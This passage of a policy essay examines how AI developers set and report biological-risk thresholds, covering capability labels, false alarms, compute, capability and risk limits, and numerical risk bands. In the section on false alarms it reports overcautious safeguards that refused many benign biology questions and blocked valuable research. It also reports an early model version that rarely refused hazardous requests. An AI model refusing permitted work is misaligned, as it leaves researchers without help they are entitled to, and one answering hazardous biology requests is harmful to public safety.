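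Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it did. It was also unsure about CB-2 but treated the model as below that threshold. Under the 5 per cent cut-off above, a developer could do this only if it put the chance that the model had passed CB-2 below that figure, which is hard to reconcile with "much less clear".

Anthropic added safeguards regardless of the label, so the label affected the release less than one might expect. New filters pass questions about frontier biology to a weaker model, and vetted users can apply for fuller access. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, and warns that a determined state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected version, for instance by stealing it. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1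 in September.

### What false alarms cost biologists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the range of biology questions sent to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

SecureBio now runs the BioTIER questions regularly to measure such errors. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37 per cent of the benign questions in October and 57 per cent in early November. Some of these questions are deliberately close to the boundary, so a model would probably refuse an ordinary student less often. Even so, a developer can evidently change the number of false alarms greatly within a few weeks.

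Restrictions can block valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Specialised tools also helped choose the candidates, so the results are not due to the language model alone.

Developers can reduce the loss by giving approved users a less restricted version. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions on the biological risk test, while Astra refused 29.2 per cent. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose, a credible use and proper access controls. A drug company can meet those conditions easily, but a two-person start-up may struggle to.

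Safeguards can also fail to stop harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in biological capability. But an early version, tested without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused a set of hazardous requests that previous models had usually refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. The model's label was High before and after the fix, so it did not reflect the problem.

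### Computing power, capability or risk

A regulator that wants a threshold anyone can check could use the number of computing operations used to train a model. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. A developer can calculate a model's operation count before training begins, but the count is a weak guide to danger, as Halstead argued.

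Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on computing power, capability and risk. They would use computing power only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and is easier to measure than risk. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given attack.

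Other industries already have such limits. American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

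Risk thresholds let developers compare biological and cyber risks in the same unit, and make it harder for them to decide after the tests that the result was acceptable. They also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. With Righetti's model, a developer could cut the estimated chance of an epidemic by more than three quarters by choosing the lower rate of intent from the appendix. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold, and basing most decisions on the capability threshold.

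The earlier illustration, run backwards, shows how this works. If society will accept 20 additional expected deaths a year from a model, then at 1,000 deaths per successful attack, the model may add at most 0.02 successful attacks a year. With five attempts a year, it may raise the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. This gives "enables" a definite meaning, but a trial would need about 2,900 people per group to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. So developers would still have to rely on easier tasks or benchmarks, and on expert judgement about how those relate to the limit.

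Official rules let companies express risk in words or numbers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider the severity and probability of risks, and the accompanying code of practice accepts estimates of both in words, numbers or a mixture. In the United States, NIST's voluntary risk management framework recommends that companies define "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues find that it gives little guidance on how. NIST's draft guidance on misuse sets no numerical limit either. Companies have mostly chosen words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the risk of cyberattacks with phrases such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry".

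### The search for a common indicator

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' separate thresholds with a common minimum that outsiders could audit. They found that all three companies' lower thresholds describe roughly the same thing, helping people with limited skills or resources make known weapons. The upper thresholds match less well, and Google has no equivalent.

They then looked for a test that could show when a model had reached the common minimum. The test had to leave room for improvement, have independent support and cover the whole path to harm.

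| Indicator | Room for improvement | Independent support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Early planning |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partial | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Not applicable | Partial | Nearly the whole path |

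No indicator met all three conditions. The second column also goes out of date quickly, since by September OpenAI was considering retiring TroubleshootingBench because it was nearly saturated. Uplift trials are the most relevant, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's. Anthropic had set a twofold gain as a warning level, and participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. The trial had so few participants, and no published confidence interval, that a ratio of 1.97 is no real evidence that the true value is below 2.

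Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a common minimum for biology, but describe what one might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold might be crossed if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded 2, provided the gains came at the practical stages where attackers are most likely to get stuck. This is a quantified "cannot rule out" rule, because it would require safeguards if those gains had at least a 10 per cent chance of doubling an attacker's chance of success.

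In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the choice of analysis would determine whether such a rule was triggered. The estimate was 1.42 for a typical task and 1.32 for the three-task sequence. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the 90th percentiles are about 2.1 and 1.97. The first analysis would therefore trigger the rule and the second would narrowly miss it, although both best estimates are well below 2. The developer would have to choose the analysis before seeing the data.

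### Wide estimates that still settle a decision

Whether a wide range in a numerical risk estimate matters depends on where the threshold lies, though people sometimes dismiss such estimates because their ranges are wide. Suppose again that the limit is 20 additional expected deaths a year, and that analysts have assessed three models, each with a 90 per cent interval that spans a factor of 100.

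| | 90% interval | Median | Mean | Compared with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 2.7 | Below |
| Model U | 50 to 5,000 | 500 | 1,330 | Above |
| Model V | 1 to 100 | 10 | 27 | Unclear |

The developer can release Model T and must restrict Model U, even though nobody knows either risk to within a factor of ten. Righetti's hypothetical AI system is also an easy case, because even a hundredth of its 12,000 additional deaths a year would be well above the limit of 20. The analysts could still have left out a scenario, so an interval that ends just short of the limit deserves less trust than one that ends far from it.

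For Model V, the decision depends on which rule the developer uses. The median is below the limit, the mean is above it, and there is a 31 per cent chance that the true figure exceeds it. A developer that has to rule out exceeding the limit would restrict the model, whereas one that goes by the median would release it. Model V is also the only one of the three models for which more evidence is likely to change the decision, so a developer with money for one more trial should spend it on this model.

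Safeguards can also resolve an unclear case. If they reliably prevented 90% of the added harm, Model V's interval would fall to between 0.1 and 10, entirely below the limit. Model U's would fall to between 5 and 500, making it the unclear case instead. Making safeguards reliable is difficult, as the early version of GPT-6.2 showed.

The limit does not account for the model's benefits. Suppose that restricting Model V would delay by one month a treatment that saves 500 lives a year. The delay would lead to about 42 deaths, more than the 27 expected deaths that a perfect restriction would prevent in a year. If approved researchers kept full access, the treatment might not be delayed. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a real model, and the benefits of a research tool are hard to predict. But leaving them out amounts to valuing them at zero. The British nuclear approach at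 least requires someone to consider the cost of reducing risk further.

### Labels with numbers attached

Developers can use both numbers and labels. They could define each label by a numerical range and attach a decision to it.

| Label | Additional expected deaths per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 1 | Release |
| Moderate | 1 to 20 | Release with monitoring |
| High | 20 to 1,000 | Release only with safeguards that bring the estimate below 20 |
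| Critical | Above 1,000 | No public release |

A developer would then describe Model V as "moderate (1 to 20 deaths a year), with a median of 10 and a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 100". It could add that the chances of low, moderate and high are 5, 64 and 31 per cent. Reporting these probabilities discourages a developer from nudging an estimate from 21 to 19 to get a better label, because they would hardly change. The developer should also publish its main reasons and say what evidence would move the model into another band. If it later changed the definition of a band, as Anthropic did with CB-2, everyone could see how large the change was.

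The scheme relies on estimates of deaths, which many biologists would refuse to give. A developer could instead define the bands by uplift on a specified set of harmless laboratory tasks, with "moderate" covering a ratio of 1.2 to 2 and "high" covering 2 to 10. Based on the estimate for a typical task in Hong and colleagues' trial, the mid-2025 models would rate as moderate, with about a 14 per cent chance of being high or above. Another laboratory could check the rating by repeating the trial. Someone would still have to decide how much uplift is tolerable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on risk.
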